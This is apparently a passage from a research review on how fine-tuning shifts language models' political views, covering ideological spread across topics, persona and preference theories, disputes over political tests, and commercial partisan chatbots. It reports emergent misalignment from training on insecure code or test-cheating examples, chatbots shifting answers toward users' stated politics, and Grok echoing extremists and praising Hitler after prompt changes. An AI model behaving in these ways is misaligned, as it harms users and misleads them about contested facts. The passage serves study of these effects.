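Scores on the prompts that pushed for extreme answers also partly reflected a general loss of caution. On prompts written to elicit hard-left views, the right-tuned model scored 0.31 for extremity, not far below the left-tuned model's 0.37 and well above the original's 0.11. On the hard-right prompts, the balanced model matched the right-tuned one at 0.28, but the right-tuned model was clearly more extreme when the team repeated that test with more answers per prompt.

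Fine-tuning barely changed most of the models' maths ability. The original GPT-4.1 solved 94.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Every tuned model scored within a percentage point of that except the one trained on false food-safety claims, which fell to 78.4%. These scores don't measure how well a model writes or reasons about politics, but they do rule out a general loss of ability as the cause of the extreme answers.

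### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws began to behave harmfully on tasks unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Graham and colleagues list later experiments that produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice or examples of cheating on tests. It appeared in several families of models, including ones that reason step by step before answering.

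In both emergent misalignment and ideological generalisation, a small set of examples on one subject changes answers on others, and fine-tuning has a larger effect than a prompt containing the same examples. When Graham and colleagues put insecure code into GPT-4.1's prompt, its average alignment score on eight test questions was 94.2 (lower is worse), compared with 87.8 for a fine-tuned model.

The training data differ, however. Insecure code is harmful in itself, but a reasonable economist might write an academic case for lower capital taxes. The results differ too. Almost nobody wants an assistant that gives malicious advice, but many people hold conservative views on both taxes and crime, so a trainer may have wanted a model that combines them. The political shift is a fault when the trainer did not intend it, or when it produces the extreme answers described above.

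Harmful examples are evidently not necessary for a broad change in a model. In later work, Betley's group found that training on outdated names for birds could lead a model to take on an unexpected identity.

### Why does a political shift spread?

The simplest explanation is that certain opinions occur together in the original training text. People who argue for lower taxes often argue for tougher sentencing, so making a model more likely to produce one view may also make it more likely to produce the other. Some of the results look like word association. In 160 questions about physical directions, the original GPT-4.1 chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the right-tuned economics model and 36.1% for the left-tuned one. Preferences for east or west did not change.

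In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer teams from the American coasts and another to prefer Southern teams. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political views, but their answers were usually similar to each other and showed no clear lean. In this test, associations between region and politics in the training text were not enough to determine the direction of the shift.

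The second explanation is that a model has learned to imitate many kinds of people and that fine-tuning selects one of them. In simplified form:

p(answer | question) = Σₖ wₖ × p(answer | question, persona k)

Each persona has a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two personas. A conservative one favours longer prison sentences with probability 0.7, and a progressive one with probability 0.1. If the conservative persona's weight is 0.2, the model favours longer sentences with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. Training on conservative answers to tax questions raises that weight to 0.9, because the conservative persona predicts those answers better. The probability of favouring longer sentences is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, even though the training included no examples about prisons.

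Selecting a persona may also be easier for the training algorithm than storing 200 separate opinions. Soligo and colleagues found that models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment, and Wang and colleagues identified persona-like features inside models that control the effect. Both results concern emergent misalignment rather than politics.

The political evidence is more indirect, but some of it fits the persona explanation better than simple association. One of the music models, trained on 150 answers from a snobbish lover of classical music, moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment. That mix makes more sense if the model took on a character, such as a particular kind of professor, than if it moved along a left–right line. Tone also mattered. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a friendly assistant's voice,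 keeping the content, the rate of extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28% to 2%. If only the opinions mattered, the rewriting should have made little difference. However, the team did not look for personas inside their models, leaving that to future work.

A third group of explanations concerns how the model stores political ideas. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used Chen's dataset to tune four small Llama and Qwen models to the left and right on each topic. They then looked for neurons, individual units in the network, whose activity differed most between the two versions:

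difference score = √( Σ (a_right − a_left)² / N )

Here a_right and a_left are a neuron's activity in the right-tuned and left-tuned models at the same position in a text, and N is the number of positions. Neurons with a high score on all six topics counted as "general political neurons" and made up about 4.35% of the total. Those with a high score on only some topics counted as topic-specific and made up about 0.65%.

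Zhang and colleagues then copied the activity of these neurons from a right-tuned model into the original while it was answering. Copying the general neurons' activity moved answers to the right across topics, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected their own topic. This is good evidence that the topics share internal mechanisms. But freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread between topics by only 20% on average, so most of the spread can evidently happen without changing them.

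A less reliable study, *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024), trained GPT-2 on Trotskyist writing and measured distances between political terms in the model's embedding space, where words with similar meanings should lie close together. The distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, while the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345. If training shifts terms in this way, it could affect every answer that uses them. But Kronlund-Drouault describes the word pairs as cherry-picked, and he did not show that the shifts changed the model's answers.

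These explanations can all be partly true. A model would learn political personas from text that groups opinions together, and it could store them in shared neurons. So far, the persona account explains the most about which views spread, while the neuron experiments provide the most direct evidence of a mechanism.

### What a partisan model loses

A model can also change in ways that have no political direction. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for such side effects. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on PoliTune's data and compared them with models that were only told to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. The role-playing models included the same two, plus Qwen 2.5, Phi-4, Gemma 3, Grok 2 and an OpenAI model.

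The audit covered four dimensions, based loosely on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of honest argument:

| Dimension | How the team measured it |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Political Compass Test, scores from three other models, and logic questions to check for damage |
| Fairness | Sentiment towards otherwise identical liberals and conservatives; anger and toxicity towards politicians |
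| Truthfulness | 259 politically relevant questions from TruthfulQA |
| Persuasiveness | Change in the opinions of 192 Americans after reading the models' arguments |

Fine-tuning and role-playing both gave the models the intended politics, but the role-playing models generally stayed further left, closer to where they had started. Fine-tuned models were also fairer to ordinary people on the other side. The models completed descriptions of 40 invented Americans, who were each presented once as a liberal and once as a conservative. The team then compared how positive the descriptions were, on a scale where 0 means equal treatment and negative numbers favour liberals. The left-wing Mistral scored −3.25 when role-playing and −1.25 when fine-tuned. The right-wing Mistral scored 2.50 and 0.50.

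The advantage was less consistent when the models described famous politicians. Fine-tuning made the left-wing Llama's descriptions of conservatives less angry than role-playing did, but it made no real difference for the left-wing Mistral.

The cost of fine-tuning appeared in the logic questions.

| Model | Original | Left-tuned | Right-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.10% | 51.21% | 60.93% |
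| Mistral 7B | 50.62% | 45.01% | 26.59% |

The right-tuned Mistral did little better than guessing on the four-option questions, and it had the largest drop in truthfulness. Fine-tuning generally reduced truthfulness more than role-playing did, especially for right-wing models, though the left-tuned models did better on politically sensitive questions.

Among the role-playing models, the larger ones took on an ideology more fully and were more truthful, but they were also more hostile to the other side. Across 18 model versions, angrier and more toxic models tended to change readers' opinions more, with a correlation of 0.64. This correlation doesn't establish that the anger caused the change in opinion.

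Korver and colleagues also report correlations of −0.51 to −0.60 between models' political scores and their truthfulness on sensitive questions. The scores rise from left to right, so models further to the right gave fewer true answers. They conclude that stronger political alignment goes with less truthfulness, but the correlations don't quite support this, because they don't show that strongly partisan models on both sides did worse than mild ones.

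The damage to reasoning may be due more to PoliTune's data than to fine-tuning in general. Korver and colleagues point out that nobody had checked the social media material for accuracy. The economics models, trained on 200 carefully written answers, lost at most one percentage point on school maths. The two experiments used different models, training methods and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. A fairer comparison would train the same model on a careful and a careless version of the same opinions.

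## Did the models' values change, or only their answers?

A person who values low taxes will usually say so on a questionnaire, and will also argue for tax cuts in an essay, object to a budget that raises taxes, and keep the view when talking to a socialist. A value in this sense is a disposition that guides behaviour across topics, wordings, tasks and conversation partners. The definition also works for chatbots, whether or not language models believe anything. Fine-tuning has changed a model's values if the new slant appears in all these settings, and only its answers if the slant appears only on tests.

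Several teams have shown that a slant can spread across topics. There is less evidence on whether it persists across wordings, tasks and users, and much of that evidence comes from ordinary chatbots rather than partisan ones.

### The dispute over political tests

Most of the evidence that RightWingGPT is right-wing comes from political orientation tests. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues doubt that such tests measure a stable property of a model. They found 12 papers that used the Political Compass Test on language models, and in ten of them the researchers pressed the models to pick one of the test's four answers, none of which is neutral.

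Röttger and colleagues gave the test's 62 statements to ten conversational models without forcing them to pick an option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, didn't pick one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals. A balanced reply is a legitimate position on a contested question, but the forced-choice format doesn't allow it.

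Small changes in wording also shifted the models' scores. The team forced the models to choose an answer and varied only the opening question, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". One change moved Mistral 7B from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) on the compass, and another moved GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 chart.

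Finally, the team had the two models write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in its written pieces. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so part of the difference may be a tendency to choose "agree" in multiple choice.

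Rozado replied in his 2024 paper that the scores had hardly varied across his ten runs of each test. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) was 8.03%, or about 0.3 points on an average score of −3.69. He also pointed out that a spinning arrow should point in random directions, whereas his results leaned the same way across retakes, models and nearly all the tests.

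The low variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rozado drew new phrases for every question while Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for a whole test. Suppose changing the wording of all 62 statements in the same way typically moves the total score by one point. If each statement instead gets its own random wording, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical movement falls to 1/√62, or about 0.13 points, assuming the statements carry equal weight and the effects are independent. So a model's average over many wordings can be very stable even when the answer a user gets depends on how they phrase the question.

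Rozado's point about direction is stronger. Even in the paraphrase experiment, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout. The tests can evidently distinguish left from right, which is most of what's needed to assess RightWingGPT. They aren't precise enough to show that one partisan model is, for example, two points more conservative than another.

Agreement among 11 questionnaires doesn't show what a model does outside questionnaires, and Rozado accepts that the objection to forced choices is the more valid one. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like an opinion. Bernardelle and colleagues, who defend the Political Compass by citing Rozado's consistent results,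 limit their own conclusions to how models score on that test.

### Does test-like training inflate the scores?

RightWingGPT's training data may make it harder to tell whether the model's values changed or only its answers. Both versions were trained on answers to political questions, and orientation tests use the same format even when their questions differ. A model could learn to give the conservative answer whenever the prompt is a short political claim, and so score far to the right on any questionnaire, yet still write balanced essays.

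The Cyprus team's results give some reason to suspect this kind of inflation. Fine-tuning separated their models more than prompting did on questionnaires, but not in votes on bills. Inflated test scores would produce that pattern, but the party labels on the bills might too.

A researcher could check this directly with little effort by training one model on conservative essays and another on the same opinions in question-and-answer form, then comparing the two on tests and in free writing. If the question-and-answer model scored much further right on the tests but wrote no differently, the format would have caused the extra shift in scores.

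### Four measures of the same models

In his 2025 report, Rozado compared 20 conversational models, six base models and his own LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT using four measures, three of which involved free writing. He had each model write 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 American topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, from senators to journalists. The prompts were neutral requests for information or ideas.

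| Measure | Material | LeftWingGPT | RightWingGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to speech in Congress | Policy recommendations and texts about public figures | Clearly closer to Democrats | Slightly closer to Republicans |
| Political viewpoint, as judged by GPT-4o mini | The same policy recommendations | Mostly left-leaning | Mostly right-leaning |
| Sentiment, as judged by GPT-4o mini | The same texts about public figures | Favours the left | Favours the right |
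| Three orientation tests | Multiple-choice answers, ten runs per test | Left | Right |

Rozado put the four results on a common scale and averaged them. The two partisan models scored closer to the extremes than any other model in the study.

The comparison with Congress needs some explanation. Rozado took speeches from 2010 to 2022 and found the 1,000 two-word terms that most distinguished each party. Democrats favoured terms such as "gun violence" and "voting rights", and Republicans favoured "illegal immigrants" and "balanced budget". He then compared how often a model used all 2,000 terms with how often each party did, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are:

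JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ), where Mᵢ = (Pᵢ + Qᵢ) / 2

Here Pᵢ is the share of term i in the model's partisan vocabulary, Qᵢ is its share in a party's, and M is the average of the two distributions. With base-2 logarithms the result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no terms in common. A model's score is the difference between two divergences:

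score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that the model's vocabulary is closer to the Democrats'. Suppose there are only two terms, "estate tax" and "death tax", and Democrats use "estate tax" 80% of the time, Republicans 20% and the model 60%. The model's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, so its score is the difference, −0.09.

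Rozado checked the method on a million news articles from 48 outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' bias ratings, so the method picks up political slant in text. But he had also used AllSides ratings to choose the magazines he trained his partisan models on. The models' scores may partly show that they write like those magazines, and a model's vocabulary can differ from the opinion it expresses. One PoliTune model, for example, used left-wing language to defend a view more common on the right.

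To explain RightWingGPT's weak result on this measure, Rozado suggests that LeftWingGPT may be more partisan, or that Republican terms such as "marine corps" and "fiscal year" are rarer in everyday language. The starting point probably matters too. Every conversational model in the study wrote more like Democrats than Republicans, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family that RightWingGPT came from. If both models shifted equally in opposite directions from there, LeftWingGPT would end up far from zero and RightWingGPT close to it.

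The four measures are also less independent than they appear, since the first three use the same two collections of text. Even so, they show that RightWingGPT's slant is not confined to multiple-choice questions, which answers the narrowest version of the objection to political tests.

Another of Rozado's experiments shows the slant in the policies the models recommend. For *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, he asked for policy recommendations for the European Union and the United Kingdom. On housing, ordinary chatbots emphasised social housing and rent control, while RightWingGPT wrote about developers, construction and supply. RightWingGPT also brought up nuclear energy, which was not among the ordinary chatbots' most frequent terms on energy policy. The magazines named as its training sources were American, so it was applying a market-minded outlook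 to places those magazines mostly did not cover.

### When the answer follows the user

Rozado's prompts gave no hint of who was asking, but real users reveal their politics all the time. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured what this does to ten ordinary chatbots, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It takes neutral questions from national election surveys as a baseline and adds three kinds of political signal:

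- **Contested terms.** The same question refers to "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other.
- **Slanted premises.** A question about immigration first mentions either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth.
- **User biographies.** The survey question stays the same, but a description of the user comes before it, giving the person's ideology, race, gender, age and education.

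Swapping the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and swapping the premises moved it by 1.14. Both figures average multiple-choice and free-text answers. Swapping the terms alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. The open-model figure is rough because the free-text reversal rate for those models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which AI judge scored the answers.

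The figure for premises is hard to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, the two premises appear in separate statements, and a model can agree, without contradicting itself, that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy. The effect of contested terms is easier to interpret, although "illegal" has a meaning that "undocumented" doesn't.

Biographies had a large effect when they stated the user's ideology and very little otherwise. The gap between answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. (Two of the ten models are missing from this part, one of them because it gave too few usable answers.)

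These results also weaken Rozado's defence of the tests. Most of the models gave very consistent multiple-choice answers when the team repeated the same prompt five times, but their answers changed when the team changed the terms or premises. A model can therefore answer consistently across retakes even if its stance depends heavily on the person asking.

So what does a baseline score describe? A simple formula helps:

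stance = b + k × u

Here b is the model's answer to an unknown user, u is +1 for a liberal user and −1 for a conservative one, and k is how far the model shifts its answer toward the user's politics. The answers given to liberal and conservative users differ by 2k, so k is about 0.3 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.74 for Qwen. Political tests measure only b. If fine-tuning moved b one point to the right and left k at 0.74, a liberal user of the tuned model would get answers only 0.26 points to the right of those the original model gives an unknown user, and might hardly notice the training.

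A baseline is still a real property of a model, because many questions carry no political signal. But it is only one point on a curve, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recommend reporting a model's susceptibility alongside it. They tested no partisan models, so it isn't known whether fine-tuning for an ideology reduces susceptibility or only shifts the baseline. They also tested single questions rather than long conversations, in which a chatbot would have more chances to adapt.

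### Did training select a persona?

If the persona explanation of ideological generalisation is right, fine-tuning only changes which of its existing personas a model uses by default. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges often liked its answers as much as those of chatbots with far more training. They concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from its original training text, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

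Critics say this underrates what fine-tuning can do. Raghavendra and colleagues, for example, reported in 2024 that models kept getting better at maths and other reasoning tasks as they were fine-tuned on more examples, which is hard to explain if the examples teach only style. Human raters may also score a wrong answer highly because it is fluent and in the right format.

The hypothesis that fine-tuning selects a persona is more plausible for politics than for maths, because a base model's training data already includes the arguments on both sides. It would explain why a few dozen examples could make a model take sides when it previously avoided doing so, and why a line in a prompt can change a model's answers so much, since a prompt could also select a persona.

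Röttger and colleagues take an intermediate position. They discuss the view that a language model is a role-player with many possible characters, so it makes little sense to assign fixed opinions to the model as a whole. But they note that companies train chatbots to have default behaviour, which makes it somewhat meaningful to ask about a chatbot's opinions. In their experiments, the models took the same position on some statements however the prompt was worded, while on others their answers varied between prompts, as if drawn from a range of opinions.

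### Did training rewrite preferences?

The rival account is that models have preferences of their own, which researchers can measure and change. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as a national carbon tax or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility, a number for how much a model favours an outcome, using this formula:

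P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5 (invented figures), the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

One set of numerical utilities can fit thousands of choices only if the choices are consistent, and the fit was good for larger models. The largest models had circular preferences, choosing x over y, y over z and z over x, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three sampled. The team could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. In a separate test on 150 American policies, most of the models clustered together politically, which is consistent with earlier reports that models lean left.

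The worries about forced choice also apply to this method. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no clear preference often picks "A" every time. They asked each question in both orders so that these answers would cancel out. This handles indifference better than an ordinary political test. In open-ended questions, though, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

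The same team tried to rewrite a model's preferences. For each question, they had Llama 3.3 70B play six American citizens with profiles from census data, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes:

L = − p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

Here p is the share of citizens who voted for A, so if four of the six did, training pushed the model towards choosing A two-thirds of the time. A second term in the loss kept the model's internal activity on general text close to what it was before training. After two epochs on 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 held-out questions, up from 73.2%.

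Mazeika and colleagues describe this as significant generalisation, but the held-out questions had the same format as the training questions and drew on the same 373 outcomes, each of which had appeared in about 55 training questions on average. A model that has learned to rank A above B and B above C can rank A above C without making a new political judgement. The retrained model also chose its highest-utility option in only 30.0% of open-ended decisions, down from 36.6% before training.

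In the simulated assembly, the model had instructions not to assume far-left views when it played a Democrat or moderate views when it played a Republican. Both instructions would tend to move the assembly to the right, so some of the reported fall in political bias may come from them rather than from the census.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate a model. The utilities they fitted for seven newer models predicted 92% of held-out choices between policies. They then had the models write pieces such as essays and grant proposals for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see this promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

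The judges could tell when work was better. 76.8% of the time, they preferred the version produced after a plain appeal to try hard, and offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. So the models responded to appeals for effort and to harmful offers, but not to their own measured preferences.

This result counts against the idea that a tuned model would pursue conservative goals. It is weaker evidence on whether the model would give conservative advice, because a conscientious ghostwriter with political views may also do equally good work for clients of every party. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused.

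Even the coherence of the preferences may depend on how researchers ask about them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of what a person would want in a flight, flat or hotel, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging someone else's wishes, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika's finding, but it does show that consistent choices between pairs don't guarantee consistency in other kinds of answer.

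### Tests that would separate the two accounts

RightWingGPT meets part of the standard for a change of values, because its slant appears in policy writing as well as on tests. It is unknown whether it would maintain a position when a user disagrees, or act on that position in a task that isn't openly political. If it did both, and also ignored instructions to drop its conservative persona, the difference between a persona and a set of values would have little practical importance. The persona and values explanations predict different behavior when users or instructions challenge the model's positions.

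Researchers could start by running POLI-SHIFT on a model fine-tuned to the right and on the original model. If fine-tuning only selected a persona, putting a liberal user's biography in the prompt should bring back many of the original answers, because the prompt also selects a persona. If fine-tuning changed the model's preferences, its answers should stay to the right whoever the user is.

A second check is to retrain the model on a few left-wing examples about one topic and see whether its old views return on all the others. If this takes far fewer examples than removing those views did, the model probably still had its old persona, and the first round of training had only suppressed it.

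The task would be harder to fake if its political relevance weren't obvious. Researchers could ask a model to divide a city's budget, rank grant applications or choose sources for a briefing, without naming parties or asking for an opinion. Judges who didn't know which model had produced each response could then look for a political slant in the choices. This would adapt Zhou and Ackerman's method to compare the content of the work instead of its quality.

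The strongest test would use a combination of views that hardly anyone holds, such as very low taxes, open borders and a ban on private cars. A base model's training data probably includes few writers with that outlook, so fine-tuning would have no ready-made persona to select. If the model learned the combination as quickly as ordinary conservatism and applied it in new tasks, that would show that fine-tuning can build a political outlook as well as select one. The citizens' assembly comes close to this test, since majority votes by a mixed group may not match any single writer's opinions. However, its makers would need to repeat the test outside the format they used for training.

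## Do partisan chatbots sold to the public have the politics they advertise?

Several companies offer the public chatbots with a declared or widely assumed political slant. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, is the clearest example, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is the best known. Arya scores as a conservative on political quizzes, but the short essays it wrote for a newspaper test leaned left far more often than right. Grok has tested as left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, depending on the version, its instructions and the question.

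### The products and how their makers built them

Gab says its chatbot Arya "was built with Christian values and conservative principles" (quoted in Schaul's 2026 Washington Post investigation, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). That statement gives Gab's aim but doesn't explain how Gab pursued it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* infers from Arya's quiz answers that Gab fine-tuned the model, though a system prompt could have produced the same answers.

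Grok's intended politics are less clear. Musk has promoted it as "anti-woke", while xAI says it is committed to political neutrality. A Grok that scored as far right as RightWingGPT would fit Musk's description but not xAI's. There is better evidence on how xAI steers Grok's politics, because reporters have rerun the system prompts the company used at different times.

Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. The Brookings researchers saw little sign of conservative fine-tuning. Truth Social seems mainly to have changed the sources, since the chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, even when they were only loosely relevant to the question. Its answers still scored on the left in both quizzes Brookings used.

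None of the tests described below included two smaller products, GIPPR and Enoch, so the only evidence of their politics is their makers' descriptions. GIPPR, named after Ronald Reagan's nickname, was an early conservative chatbot from the browser company TUSK. It depended on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI cut off its access in 2023. Enoch comes from Brighteon, the company of the alternative-health publisher Mike Adams, who says his team retrained an existing model on alternative-media writing.

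None of the tests included a left-wing commercial product either. The nearest counterpart to Arya is the left-wing answer on the DepolarizingGPT website.

### Arya on two kinds of test

The Brookings researchers tested the paid version of Arya in late 2025, along with six other chatbots. They used the Political Compass Test and a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into groups, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They generated three answers to each question and normally kept the most common one.

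Arya fell into the faith-and-flag group and was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass. It rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined. But Arya's answers differed between attempts on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

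Schaul's test for the Post, published in June 2026, had very different results. He sent political questions to six models through their APIs, which developers use to build the models into their own software. The questions came from a study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. According to Stanford's business school, that study asked 24 models 30 questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers.

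The Post replaced the panel with one reporter, who marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Answers were much shorter than in the original study because a system prompt limited them to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. To check consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had an AI model classify the replies. The model's classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

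The percentages in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* correspond to these counts out of 30:

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 2 | 7 |
| Arya | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 | 28 |

Schaul reports that Arya responded with a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one. The table gives a ratio of 15 to 1 if only one-sided answers are counted, and 29 to 15 if mixed answers are counted for both sides. The figure of 12 may come from the repeated runs. The 15 to 1 ratio is fragile, because a second right-only answer would have halved it. It is safer to say that half of Arya's answers argued only for the left and almost none argued only for the right.

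Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 33%, a difference of two answers. If each of its 22 one-sided answers had been equally likely to lean left or right, a split at least this uneven would occur more than four times in five. So the Post's data show that Grok was often one-sided, but not that it favoured the left.

Arya's two results could both be accurate, because it may have learned to pick conservative options without learning to write conservative prose. How each tester reached the model may matter even more. Brookings tested the product that Gab sells, while the Post sent its own system prompt through the API. If much of Arya's conservatism comes from instructions that Gab adds in its app, the Post may have tested the model without them. Gab may also have changed the model in the months between the two tests. It did not respond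 to the Post. Putting the Post's questions to the paid app would show how much the means of access matters.

### What the 30-word limit does

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong, replicates the Post's test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The results were similar under the original conditions. Further tests removed first the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions built around a fringe position. The last test kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

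| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Presenting two sides of an argument in 30 words is hard. Another line in the Post's prompt, "Do not give the essay a title", may also have contributed to the slant, because an essay usually argues for one side. Rewording that line to avoid "essay" seemed to reduce the slant, though the difference was within the margin of error.

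Some of the lean remained. Under a stricter scoring rule, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers in the last condition showed at least some preference for the left, though most of them also gave the right's arguments.

The replication did not include Arya or Grok. All six models in the Post's test had the same word limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain why Arya gave slightly more left-only answers than Claude. The fringe questions are a better explanation. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, and the Post treated opposition as left-leaning. Most Republicans also oppose this, so a chatbot could oppose it and still be conservative. Some of Arya's 15 left-only answers may have been to questions like this.

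### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

In early tests, Grok's answers leaned left. Rozado's 2024 study included Grok among its 24 models, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left than X might like* reports that its answers, like most of the others', fell left of centre. Just before the 2024 presidential election, Rowley (2024) asked five chatbots, including Grok, whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris had the right policy on a series of issues. *The AI Chatbots Are Rooting for Kamala* reports that, with one exception, they always chose Harris.

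The best evidence on what happened next is a New York Times analysis, which The Decoder summarises in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates to see how Grok's answers changed with its instructions.

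| Date in 2025 | Change to the instructions | What Grok did |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval | Repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the addition |
| 6 July | Be "politically incorrect" | Blamed the left for more political violence since 2016, a question it had avoided in May |
| Soon after 6 July | xAI temporarily withdrew the instruction | Had by then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks |
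| 11 July | Be more independent and don't blindly trust the mainstream media | Moved further right on more than half the questions |
| 15 July | xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | |

Musk was partly responsible for this. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

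xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts in a statement on 12 July and said that the underlying language model was not to blame. It blamed a change to the surrounding code, live for about 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them.

This explanation fits the rest of the evidence, since changing a chatbot's instructions can alter its behaviour within hours, and xAI could undo the change just as fast. But the episode was not purely an accident, because xAI had deliberately told Grok to be politically incorrect, and the model could evidently produce praise of Hitler once its instructions made such replies more likely.

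The Times also tried a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same 41 questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that the public Grok's slant came mostly from its prompt.

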